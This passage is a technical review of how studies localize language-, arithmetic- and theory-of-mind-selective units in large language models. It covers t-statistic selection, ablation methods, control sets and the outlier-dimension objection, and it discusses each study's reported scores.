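The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 131,072 units, the threshold is about 0.0000004. The invented unit, with a t of 5.0 on 240 texts, has a p-value of about 0.0000007 and would narrowly fail. A less strict method limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, rather than the chance of getting any at all. The invented unit would pass under this method if a few other units had equally extreme values. AlKhamissi and colleagues used this kind of correction to chart how selective each block was, but not to choose which units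 to ablate.

A threshold allows for a model having few or no units of the required kind. But the number of units that pass also depends on the number of texts. If a unit's means differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.30, its t is 0.7 with 240 texts per condition and 4.7 with 10,000. With enough texts, most units might pass, and the selection would again depend on the 1% cap.

Selecting a fixed share of units lets researchers ablate the same proportion of every model. A 1% share is 768 units in GPT2-XL and 1,310 in Mistral 7B. The percentage is arbitrary, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that 1% may not match the number of units specialised for demanding tasks. They tried four shares between 0.125% and 1% for language, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their key analyses with 0.5% and 5%. It would also help if researchers reported the lowest t-value among the selected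 units, because a value of 2.4 would be close to what noise produces, while 15 would not.

### Last token or average

The four studies also differ in how they pool, rank and compare units:

| Study | Pooling | Ranking | Units kept | Control sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | last token for language, average for arithmetic and theory of mind | highest t | top 1%, and smaller shares for language | random, 3 draws |
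| Jamaa and colleagues | average | highest t | top 1% | random, 15 draws; lowest t |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | last token before the answer | largest absolute t | significant units, at most 1% | smallest absolute t |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | last token | highest t, using absolute activations | top 1%, also 0.5% and 5% | random, 4 draws |

Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. Those activations also depend on the last token itself and on the model's prediction of the next one. If both sentences in a minimal pair end with the same full stop, any difference in activations there must come from the earlier words. When sentences are compared with lists of non-words, part of the difference may come from the final tokens themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured activations at the last token before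 the answer, where the model is about to choose an option.

Averaging over tokens reduces the influence of any single token, but it can also hide a brief response. Suppose a unit's response rises by 5 at one decisive token in a 100-token story and doesn't change at the others. Its average rises by only 0.05, the same as for a unit whose response rises by 0.05 at every token.

The README lists last-token pooling as the default, so anyone who runs the released theory of mind localizer without changing this setting will use a different measurement from the one in the paper.

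### Positive and negative values

Zero is not a resting level for a unit. The next block may multiply the unit's value by a negative weight, so a change from −2 to −6 can matter as much as a change from 2 to 6. Studies handle negative values in three ways, which can select different units. The averages below are invented, and "yes" means the unit could rank highly if its values were consistent enough.

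| Response to target texts | Response to control texts | Highest t | Highest t, using absolute activations | Largest absolute t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| −6 | −2 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | −3 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 6 | no | no | yes |
| 3 for half the texts, −3 for the rest | 0 | no | yes | no |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the absolute values of the activations before calculating t, and they describe this as the method of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Jamaa and colleagues also built on that method, but their formulas keep the signs. The paper by AlKhamissi and colleagues refers to a difference in "activation magnitude", which could mean either absolute or signed values.

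Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the signs of the activations but ranked units by the absolute value of t, so their method also selects units that respond more to the control condition. For example, a unit selected with a false-belief contrast might be more active when nobody in the story has a false belief.

### Paired and unpaired tests

Welch's test treats the target and control texts as two unrelated groups. When each target has a matching control, researchers can instead calculate the difference within each pair and test whether the average difference is zero:

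t = D / (w/√n)

Here D is the average difference, w is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. The value of w depends on how closely the unit's responses to the two texts in a pair are correlated:

w² = u² + v² − 2ρuv

Here ρ is the correlation, and u and v are the standard deviations in the two conditions. Two versions of the same story share most of their words, so ρ can be high. If ρ were 0.9 for the invented unit, w would be 0.153, and ten pairs would give a t of 3.1 instead of 1.0. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a paired test for the two localizers whose items matched exactly and an unpaired test for the other two.

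Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the unpaired test even though their sentences came in pairs. With 1,000 pairs for each grammatical rule, they had less need for the paired test's extra sensitivity, but the choice of test can still change how units rank. Suppose a unit's value is on average 0.01 higher for the grammatical sentence in a pair, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 across pairs. Suppose also that the unit's value has a standard deviation of 0.30 across sentences. With 1,000 pairs, the paired test gives a t of 32 and the unpaired test gives 0.7. The unit responds reliably to the error, but the change is tiny compared with its variation across sentences and may make no difference to later blocks. The unpaired test ranks units higher when the change is large compared with this variation.

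### Block outputs and their parts

The output of block 20 is a token's initial vector plus every change the first 20 blocks made. If block 10 raises one coordinate in response to sentences and no later block alters it, the difference will appear in the outputs of blocks 10 to 32, and the localizer will count it as 23 separate units. If every difference lasted this long, 57 coordinates would fill a selection of 1,310 units.

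The same accumulation affects ablation. Setting a unit to zero in the output of block 20 erases what the initial vector and all 20 blocks contributed to that coordinate, not just what block 20 added. Block 21 can then write a new value there, which remains unless the researchers also ablate that coordinate in block 21's output.

Measuring the attention and MLP parts separately shows what each one adds. The example model has 262,144 such values, two for every unit, and ablating one removes only that part's contribution. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this finer search in addition to their main one. Jamaa and colleagues, who used only block outputs, suggest that reasoning about mathematics or other people may depend on computations inside the blocks that they did not measure. All these methods measure one coordinate at a time and, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues note, could miss structure spread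 across a combination of coordinates.

### Control sets

Ablating any 1,310 units might damage a model, so researchers also ablate random sets of the same size to measure this general damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random sets from the units outside the selection, and note that some of these may also be language-selective. Jamaa and colleagues drew from all units, so in the example model a random set would include about 13 of the top 1,310. Both methods may slightly underestimate the effect of the selected units.

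A random set is also spread evenly over the model, with about 41 units in each of the 32 blocks, whereas language-selective units tend to cluster in certain blocks. Removing several hundred units from one block may do more harm than removing 41 from each, even if the units are unimportant. Researchers could control for this by drawing as many random units from each block as it has language-selective units. They could also match the two sets on the typical size of their units' values.

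The number of random sets drawn for comparison limits how strong the evidence from a single model can be. With 3 random sets, there is a one in four chance that ablating the selected units does more harm than ablating any of the random sets by luck alone. With 15 sets the chance is one in 16, and it takes 19 to reach one in 20. Studies with few random sets therefore depend on finding the same pattern across several models or tasks.

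Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their selected units with an equal number of units that had the smallest absolute t among those that failed the significance test. Jamaa and colleagues wanted a similar comparison and describe their "bottom" units as the least involved in the task, but they chose the units with the lowest signed t. Those are the units that respond most strongly to the control condition. For the arithmetic localizer, they respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and a model could well need them to do mathematics. The README of the released code calls the lowest percentile "least-selective", which would be misleading for the same reason if the program ranks units by signed t.

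The released code can also run a localizer on an untrained model. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so any stable preference its units show must come from the model's design and from differences between the stimuli, such as which tokens they contain.

### Zero, average and swapped values

Jamaa et al., Tsvilodub et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. all set the selected units to zero in their main experiments. Zeroing a unit can also affect all the other coordinates if zero is far from the unit's usual value.

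Before each attention and MLP step, the model rescales the token's vector to keep its size roughly constant. Many models do this by dividing each coordinate by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. If 4,095 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a value of 50, as can happen in an outlier dimension, the root mean square is √((4,095 + 2,500)/4,096), or about 1.27. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces this to about 1.00, so the other coordinates are 27% larger after rescaling than they would otherwise be. The next step then receives a distorted version of information that the researchers meant to leave alone.

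Replacing the unit's value with its average over many texts would preserve the 50 and avoid most of this distortion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiment with averages, and ablating the selected units again did more harm than ablating random ones, so the abnormal zeros cannot fully explain their result.

A unit's average can be a value that it rarely or never takes. For example, a unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half has an average of 5. The choice of texts also matters, because an average over sentences may leave a constant signal that the input is language, while an average over non-word lists would remove it.

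Researchers can also replace a unit's value with the one it had for another input. For example, while the model processes a sentence, they can give the selected units the values those units had for a list of non-words. Each replacement is a value the model produced, although it may not fit with the rest of the vector. If the swap changes the model's answer, the selected units carry information that distinguishes the two inputs. The method works best with minimal pairs of equal length, because each token then has an obvious counterpart. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider ablating whole sets of units a coarse method, and recommend methods that swap activations to find out what single units do.

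### Measuring the loss

The size of the loss depends partly on how researchers score the model's answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the probability of each possible answer and counted the most probable as the model's choice. Jamaa and colleagues had the model write the letter of its answer, to test whether it could still understand the prompt. If a damaged model favoured the right answer but failed to produce a valid letter, only the second method would record a loss.

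Guessing also limits how far ablation can lower a model's score. On questions with two options, guessing gets about 50% right, so a model that scored 55% before ablation can drop only about five points. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tested each model only on datasets where it had performed above chance before ablation.

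## The language localizer: sentences against non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language localizer on 18 language models and selected the 1% of units in each that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words. This method selects units from any model, whether or not it has a language network, so the evidence for such a network comes from two further experiments. The team ablated the units to see which abilities the models lost, and recorded the units' responses to other kinds of text.

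The team ablated language units in only ten of the 18 models: GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. The other eight had all been trained further to follow instructions, and the team used them only to test its arithmetic and theory of mind localizers. Claims about what language units do therefore rest on ten models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, rather than on the 18 behind claims about where the units lie.

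### Where the units lie

The team mapped the units in two ways. One map gives the percentage of each block's units that belong to the model's top 1%. The other uses a selectivity index for each block:

index = (1/d) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the units with pᵢ < 0.05

Here d is the hidden dimension and pᵢ is the unit's p-value, corrected for the number of tests. Each unit that passes the test adds between 0.95 and 1, so the index is close to the share of the block's units whose responses to sentences and non-words differ reliably. If 1,000 of a block's 4,096 units pass, the index is between 0.23 and 0.24. If the test was two-sided, the index also includes units that prefer non-words, which the top 1% excludes.

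Language units cluster in certain blocks, and their distribution stays similar after a model is trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the localizer picks out something stable, though it could be a stable artefact. The clusters may also contain fewer distinct coordinates than units, since a difference in one coordinate can persist across many blocks and be counted again in each. The maps only count units per block, so they can't show how often this happened.

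### What the models lost

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the ablated models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 subtasks on syntax. BLiMP has 67 subtasks, each with 1,000 minimal pairs that test syntax, word forms or meaning. GLUE has eight subtasks on broader language understanding, and for these the team put two worked examples in the prompt.

Ablating language units visibly damaged the text the models produced. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". With the top 1% of their language units ablated, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated "of An O". When the team ablated random units instead, four of the five models in the published example still finished the sentence correctly, while Gemma-2B wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb".

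The table below shows the paper's scores, out of 100, averaged over the ten models. Scores in the last two columns are also averaged over the three benchmarks, and the random figures are also averaged over three random sets per model.

| Share ablated | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE | All three | All three, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
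| 0.25% | 53.9 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 40.5 | 62.9 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing 0.125% of units lowered the models' scores by about 12 points when those were language units and by 0.3 when they were random. The paper reports these effects as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. It was 0.8 for language units, conventionally considered large, and 0.1 for random units.

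The paper also reports a p-value for the language units of less than "5⁻⁴³", which probably means 5 × 10⁻⁴³. Ten model averages could hardly produce a value that small, so the test presumably treated many scores from the same model as separate observations. Those scores are not independent, so the p-value exaggerates the evidence. A simpler comparison is still convincing, because at each of the four sizes, all ten models scored lower without their language units than without random ones. If the two kinds of unit mattered equally, the chance of that result at any one size would be about one in a thousand.

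The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives each model's average over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
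| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 46.7 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Gemma-2B lost 24 points when the team ablated 46 units. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two points when they ablated 163, and its SyntaxGym score did not fall. GPT2-XL declined gradually as more units were ablated, whereas LLaMA-2-13B dropped 25 points when the share of ablated units rose from 0.25% to 0.5%. With 1% ablated, several models scored close to chance. On BLiMP, where guessing gets half the pairs right, Gemma-7B scored 49 and LLaMA-2-13B scored 51.

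Part of the gap between language and random units could come from where the language units cluster, because the random sets did not have the same number of units in each block as the language set.

### The GLUE tasks that suffered least

Among the GLUE subtasks, the models' performance fell most on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). It fell much less on QNLI (judging whether a passage answers a question) and WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to).

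AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that QNLI and WNLI may depend on other units that are not specific to language. That would be interesting because finding an answer in a passage takes some reasoning as well as grammar. Another possibility is that some models were already guessing on these subtasks, so ablation couldn't make them much worse. Five of the ten models averaged 45 to 51 on GLUE before ablation. Their scores on each subtask before ablation would show which explanation is more likely.

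### Responses to other kinds of text

The team also recorded how strongly the selected units responded to new texts, including the four conditions described earlier: sentences, scrambled words, Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled Jabberwocky. The team had not used any of the new sentences or non-words to select the units.

In people, the language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled Jabberwocky. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* also describes human language regions as responding more to real words than to non-words, and more to structured strings than to unstructured ones. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on average, but randomly chosen units did not.

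The new sentences and non-words confirm that the preference was not noise, but only the two intermediate conditions help explain it. The table below shows the pattern each of three explanations predicts.

| If the units respond to | Sentences | Scrambled words | Jabberwocky | Scrambled Jabberwocky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real content words | high | high | low | low |
| sentence structure | high | low | high | low |
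| how predictable the text is | high | middle | middle | low |

Neither of the first two explanations can account for the observed pattern alone. A combination of them could, and so could predictability, because scrambling a sentence and replacing its content words both make the next word harder to predict.

The units responded less to C++ code than to natural language, which is evidence against predictability being the whole explanation. They also responded less to arithmetic equations and random characters. The human language network likewise responds weakly to arithmetic and code.

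The similarity to the brain is weaker than the averages suggest. If half of the selected units responded only to real content words and half only to structure, each giving 1 when its feature was present and 0 when it was absent, their average would be 1 for sentences, 0.5 for scrambled words, 0.5 for Jabberwocky and 0 for scrambled Jabberwocky. This matches the human pattern, but no single unit in this example responds to both words and structure, whereas each region of the human language network is sensitive to both. Responses from single units, or a count of the units that show the full pattern, would test the resemblance better.

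### Earlier work on a "core linguistic region"

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already found a small part of a model that seemed essential for language, using parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of activations. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, they continued training LLaMA-2 on six languages and looked for the parameters that changed least. They reasoned that the model should already have learned the rules common to all languages, so the parameters encoding those rules would change little. Disturbing 1% of the parameters, chosen this way, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000, while disturbing a random 1% left it at 6.8.

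Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as a uniform choice among eight tokens. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity of 71,000 was worse than uniform guessing because the model gave most of its probability to wrong tokens.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, replaced the first method with an estimate of each parameter's importance. They multiplied each parameter by the gradient of the model's prediction error, which approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. Zeroing the 3% of parameters with the highest scores raised perplexity above 40,000 in each of 11 languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and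 Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) applied the same method to newer multilingual models. Zeroing parameters that matter for English, Chinese and French alike raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing those that matter for one language did more selective damage.

A follow-up experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes it doubtful that the core region stores linguistic knowledge. They zeroed the top 1% of parameters, which raised the model's perplexity on English text from about 14 to over 4 million, and then trained the model on Chinese text. When they let the zeroed parameters change, 2,000 Chinese samples were enough to bring the English perplexity back to 14.4. The team concluded that the model had rebuilt its linguistic competence in those same parameters. But a model can hardly learn English from 2,000 samples of Chinese, so most of its English must have survived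 in the parameters that weren't zeroed. The zeroed parameters look more like something the rest of the model needs to work at all.

When the team instead held the zeroed parameters at zero during training on Chinese, the model relearned Chinese using its other parameters. This did not restore its English, where perplexity was still about 5,300 after 200,000 samples.

### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that AlKhamissi and colleagues' results could have a similarly mundane explanation. Their argument has four premises:

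1. Activations are seldom zero, so setting them to zero can put a model in an abnormal state and harm it even if the units are unimportant.
2. Some units, which they call outlier neurons, have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer.
3. Methods that look for differences in activation tend to select these units because their values are large.
4. Models depend so heavily on these units that merely storing their values less precisely is disastrous.

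They conclude that the localizer may have found outlier dimensions instead of a language network, and that ablating these would explain the damage.

The first two premises are well supported. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the fourth. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they reset a single parameter to its initial value, and perplexity rose from 5.9 to about 83,000. The parameter was part of the rescaling step at the start of the model and belonged to dimension 2100, an outlier dimension. One number cannot contain the grammar of a language, so this result also shows that a component can be essential to a model without storing the ability that fails when it is changed.

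### Why size alone cannot cause selection

The third premise is wrong as a claim about the method AlKhamissi and colleagues used. They ranked units by a t-statistic, which does not depend on the scale of a unit's values. If every response of a unit becomes c times larger, both its means and both its standard deviations also become c times larger:

t = (cA − cB) / √(c²u²/n + c²v²/m) = (A − B) / √(u²/n + v²/m)

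The factor c cancels, so scaling up all of a unit's responses does not change its t. If the invented unit from the previous section had values 20 times larger, its means would be 16 and 13 and its standard deviations 6 and 7, but its t would still be 5.0. A permanently high value gives no advantage either, because adding a constant to all of a unit's responses changes neither the difference between its means nor its standard deviations.

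The team ranked units by t-value. If it had used the raw difference between conditions, the enlarged unit would have scored 3 and the original 0.15, and the premise would hold. The paper's phrase "maximize the difference in activation magnitude" could suggest a raw difference, but the same sentence specifies t-values.

If an outlier dimension has no better chance of selection than any other, the objection can't explain the results in all ten models. Each of its 32 units in a 32-block model would have a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. Treating the blocks as independent, the chance that at least one is selected would be

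1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.27

With two outlier dimensions, it would be about 47%. Neighbouring blocks are not independent, so a selection is more likely to contain an outlier dimension in many blocks or in none. Either way, many of the ten models should have avoided heavy damage, but all ten were heavily damaged at 1%.

### What survives of the objection

An outlier dimension could still have a high t for reasons other than its size. Suppose its value averages 50 for sentences and 49.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each condition. With 240 texts per condition, its t would be about 11, well above that of the invented unit, because its value is steady within each condition compared with the difference between conditions.

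In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of several models push the model towards predicting frequent words. A word such as "the" is often a sensible guess in ordinary English but rarely one in the middle of a non-word, so a dimension with this role could respond differently to sentences and non-words. Such a dimension would be both an outlier and part of how the model produces language, so the two explanations, outliers and a language network, may partly overlap.

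Taking absolute values before calculating t, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, can also favour units whose values stay far from zero. A unit that averages 1 for sentences and −1 for non-words can lose its whole difference when the signs are removed. If the same unit had a constant offset of 50, it would average 51 and 49, and the difference would remain. Differences in scale alone still don't affect t. The same problem may apply to AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose wording doesn't make clear whether they took absolute values.

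If the localizer selects an outlier dimension, zeroing it can do disproportionate damage, because removing a very large value changes how the model rescales all the others. Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing the outlier dimensions of the last layer greatly reduced next-token accuracy in most models, though not all. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

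### Did the random sets hit outliers?

The random sets indirectly test how much harm a single outlier dimension does. A random 1% of units has the same 27% chance of including a given dimension in at least one of 32 blocks, while a random 0.125% has a 4% chance. If each of the ten models had just one outlier dimension in all its blocks, about eight of the 30 random sets at 1% should have included it in at least one block.

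In nine of the ten models, ablating a random 1% of units lowered the score by less than three points. The average drop would be much larger if ablating an outlier dimension always ruined the model, so doing this in a single block probably causes limited harm, at least in most blocks. Outlier dimensions could still explain the effect of ablating the language units, because those units may include the same outlier dimension in many consecutive blocks, which would leave the model unable to restore its value.

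Gemma-2B is the exception. Ablating a random 1% of its units lowered its SyntaxGym score from 80.2 to 65.9 and its BLiMP score from 81.1 to 72.2. The lower scores are averages over three random sets of units. If ablating two of the sets had no effect, the model must have scored about 37 on SyntaxGym and 54 on BLiMP without the third, very close to the 38 and 56 it scored without its top 0.125% of language units. The published averages aren't enough to confirm that one set caused the whole drop, but we would expect this pattern if losing a few critical units can disable this small model, whether or not a localizer selects them.

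The effect of ablating more units also varies between models. Most of Gemma-2B's drop in score came with the first 46 units, as one would expect if they included something the whole model depends on. GPT2-XL lost a few points at each step. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 69 out of 100 with 655 units ablated, so either those units contained no critical outlier or the model can work without it. The objection may therefore hold for only some models.

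### Tests that leave outliers alone

The direct way to settle the question is to repeat the ablation without touching any outlier dimensions, as Zhang and colleagues did for their core region of parameters. They identified dimensions 1512 and 2533 as the outliers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and 2100 and 4743 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

In the larger model, disturbing either outlier dimension in every layer did far more damage than disturbing any of the next three most important dimensions. But the outliers can't account for all of the core region's importance, because when the team removed the region and left the outliers' parameters in place, it found that other dimensions in the region were critical too.

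This result weakens the objection but does not answer it. Zhang and colleagues chose parameters by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, so they were bound to find critical ones. The localizer chooses units by their response to sentences, and it might select important units of ordinary size, outliers, or both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues provide another partial check. They ablated units by replacing their activations with averages, which left any outlier near its usual value, but they used a different contrast.

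AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report whether the units selected by the language localizer include outlier dimensions, and no published test appears to have excluded them. Such a test would not be difficult, because the released code saves the list of selected units. Researchers could look for known outliers in the list, replace them with the next most selective units, and repeat the ablation. They could also add the same outliers to the random sets. If the gap between language and random units remained after both changes, outliers could not explain it.

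### Necessary for text or specific to language

Even if the outlier objection were wrong, the ablations would not show that the units are specific to language, because a unit may be necessary for producing text of any kind. The rescaling parameter in LLaMA-2 is an extreme example, since without it the model would presumably fail at arithmetic and code as well as at English.

All three benchmarks consist of language tasks, so low scores on them can't distinguish a language deficit from a general breakdown. Hanna and colleagues make the same criticism of Zhang and colleagues' core region, since nobody had shown that disrupting it harms language selectively. In the brain, the evidence for specificity comes largely from people who lose language but can still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show nothing comparable, because ablating the language units leaves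 a model unable to understand its input and therefore "unable to perform any task presented verbally".

They attribute this to the models' input being "solely language-based". That is true of the word problems in most benchmarks, but a text model can also process material that contains no English. An experimenter can give it "151 + 192 =", a repeating list of numbers, or a fragment of code, and measure how well it predicts the next token. The team had already recorded the units' responses to equations and C++ code. The paper does not report how well the ablated models predicted those texts, which would have been a natural test of specificity.

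If ablating the units raised a model's surprisal on English far more than on code and equations, the units would be specific to language in roughly the sense used for the brain. If it raised surprisal equally on all three, the units would be necessary for the model's operation in general. An intermediate result is also possible, since code contains English words and has grammatical rules of its own. Researchers would need to test several kinds of material and check that the intact model predicts each one well.

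The damage also does not show that the localizer found everything a model needs for language. Ablating part of a mechanism can be enough to disable it, as Hanna and colleagues point out. To test whether the selected units are sufficient, researchers would have to keep them and ablate the rest of the model. The selected 1% of units would almost certainly fail this test, because they are only some coordinates of the block outputs, and later blocks use them together with thousands of others.

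## Localizers for hard arithmetic and false beliefs

Ablating a model's language units can make it fail at almost everything, since nearly every test uses words. Units for arithmetic or for reasoning about beliefs allow a better test of specialisation, because a model could lose one of these abilities and keep the other. Three studies that looked for such units reached different conclusions. AlKhamissi and colleagues found them in some models, but Jamaa and colleagues found no good evidence for them. Tsvilodub and colleagues reported that models have units for theory of mind and that these units also help the models understand irony and other indirect language.

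### Arithmetic units and the MATH benchmark

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models trained to follow instructions. They ablated the 1% of units most selective for hard sums over easy ones, and compared the drop in score with that from ablating three random sets of units. The test was a multiple-choice version of MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 problems in algebra, geometry, probability and other topics. Each problem has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

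| Model | Intact | Arithmetic units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 |
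| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 |

The team concluded that the first three models in the table have specialised units. Phi-3.5-Mini is the clearest case, because ablating its arithmetic units lowered its score by eight points, while ablating random units did not lower it. LLaMA-2-13B fell to chance, but it had started only four points above chance. Ablating Qwen2.5-3B's arithmetic units lowered its score by nine points, but ablating random units lowered it just as much, so the drop is not strong evidence of specialised units.

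MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The brain's multiple demand network responds more as tasks get harder, so AlKhamissi and colleagues expected larger losses on harder problems and reported this pattern in the same three models. Their results table gives this little support. Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest problems and 5 on the hardest, partly because it began only seven points above guessing on the hardest. It lost about half of its lead over guessing on the easiest level and two thirds on the hardest. Gemma-1.1-7B lost between three and five points at every level, with no trend. LLaMA-2-13B came closest to the prediction, since it improved slightly on the easiest level and lost four to seven points on each of the others.

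The levels may also be a poor measure of what is difficult for a model. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 40 on the easiest problems and 39 on the hardest before any ablation.

### Theory of mind units and the ToMi benchmark

For theory of mind, the team used 620 short stories from the ToMi benchmark in which someone moves an object. In 231 of them, the question is about a character who was absent during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is. In the other 389, the character saw the move and has a true belief. The model answers by choosing between two locations.

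The next table gives each model's score on the false-belief questions, followed by the average of its scores on the two kinds of question.

| Model | False belief: intact | ToM units ablated | Random ablated | Average: intact | ToM units ablated | Random ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
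| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 68.5 | 58.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
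| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 53.5 |

The paper reports four models with specialised units, apparently the first four in the table. Ablating theory of mind units lowered each of these models' scores on false-belief questions by about 15 points, while ablating random units lowered them by 4 to 10. LLaMA-2-7B shows a similar gap between the two ablations, but mainly because ablating random units raised its score.

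False-belief scores are hard to interpret on their own. The right answer is normally the object's old location if the character didn't see it moved and its new location if the character did. A model that always names the new location will get every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right. LLaMA-3.2-3B comes close, scoring 10 on false-belief questions and 93 on true-belief questions. An ablation that makes a model favour the new location will lower its false-belief score.

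Losing theory of mind could produce this shift, since young children who fail false-belief tests also name the object's real location. But ablating random units can produce it too. In Phi-3.5-Mini, random ablation lowered the false-belief score from 51 to 18 and raised the true-belief score from 86 to 97. Ablating the model's theory of mind units had almost the same effect.

Averaging the two scores is useful because a model that always names the same location gets 50. On this average, the scores of Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B still fell clearly more without their theory of mind units than without random units. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score fell slightly more, and LLaMA-2-13B's slightly less. Across all ten models, the mean score is 60.0 without theory of mind units and 60.1 without random units.

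The team also tried ablating 2% of units instead of 1%. The gap on false-belief questions grew from 5 points to 26 in Mistral-7B, which made that model the best candidate for having specialised units. Phi-3.5-Mini had no gap at 1% but a 20-point gap at 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating random units became far more damaging than ablating theory of mind units. The number of models that seem to have specialised units therefore depends on how many units researchers ablate.

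### Counting successes among ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues report a significant effect in the three models with the arithmetic pattern and in the four with the theory of mind pattern. They appear to have grouped the models by their results and then tested those same results, which is a form of double dipping. Even if ablating the selected units made no difference on average, some of the ten models would show a gap in the expected direction by chance, and a test on just those models would tend to find an effect.

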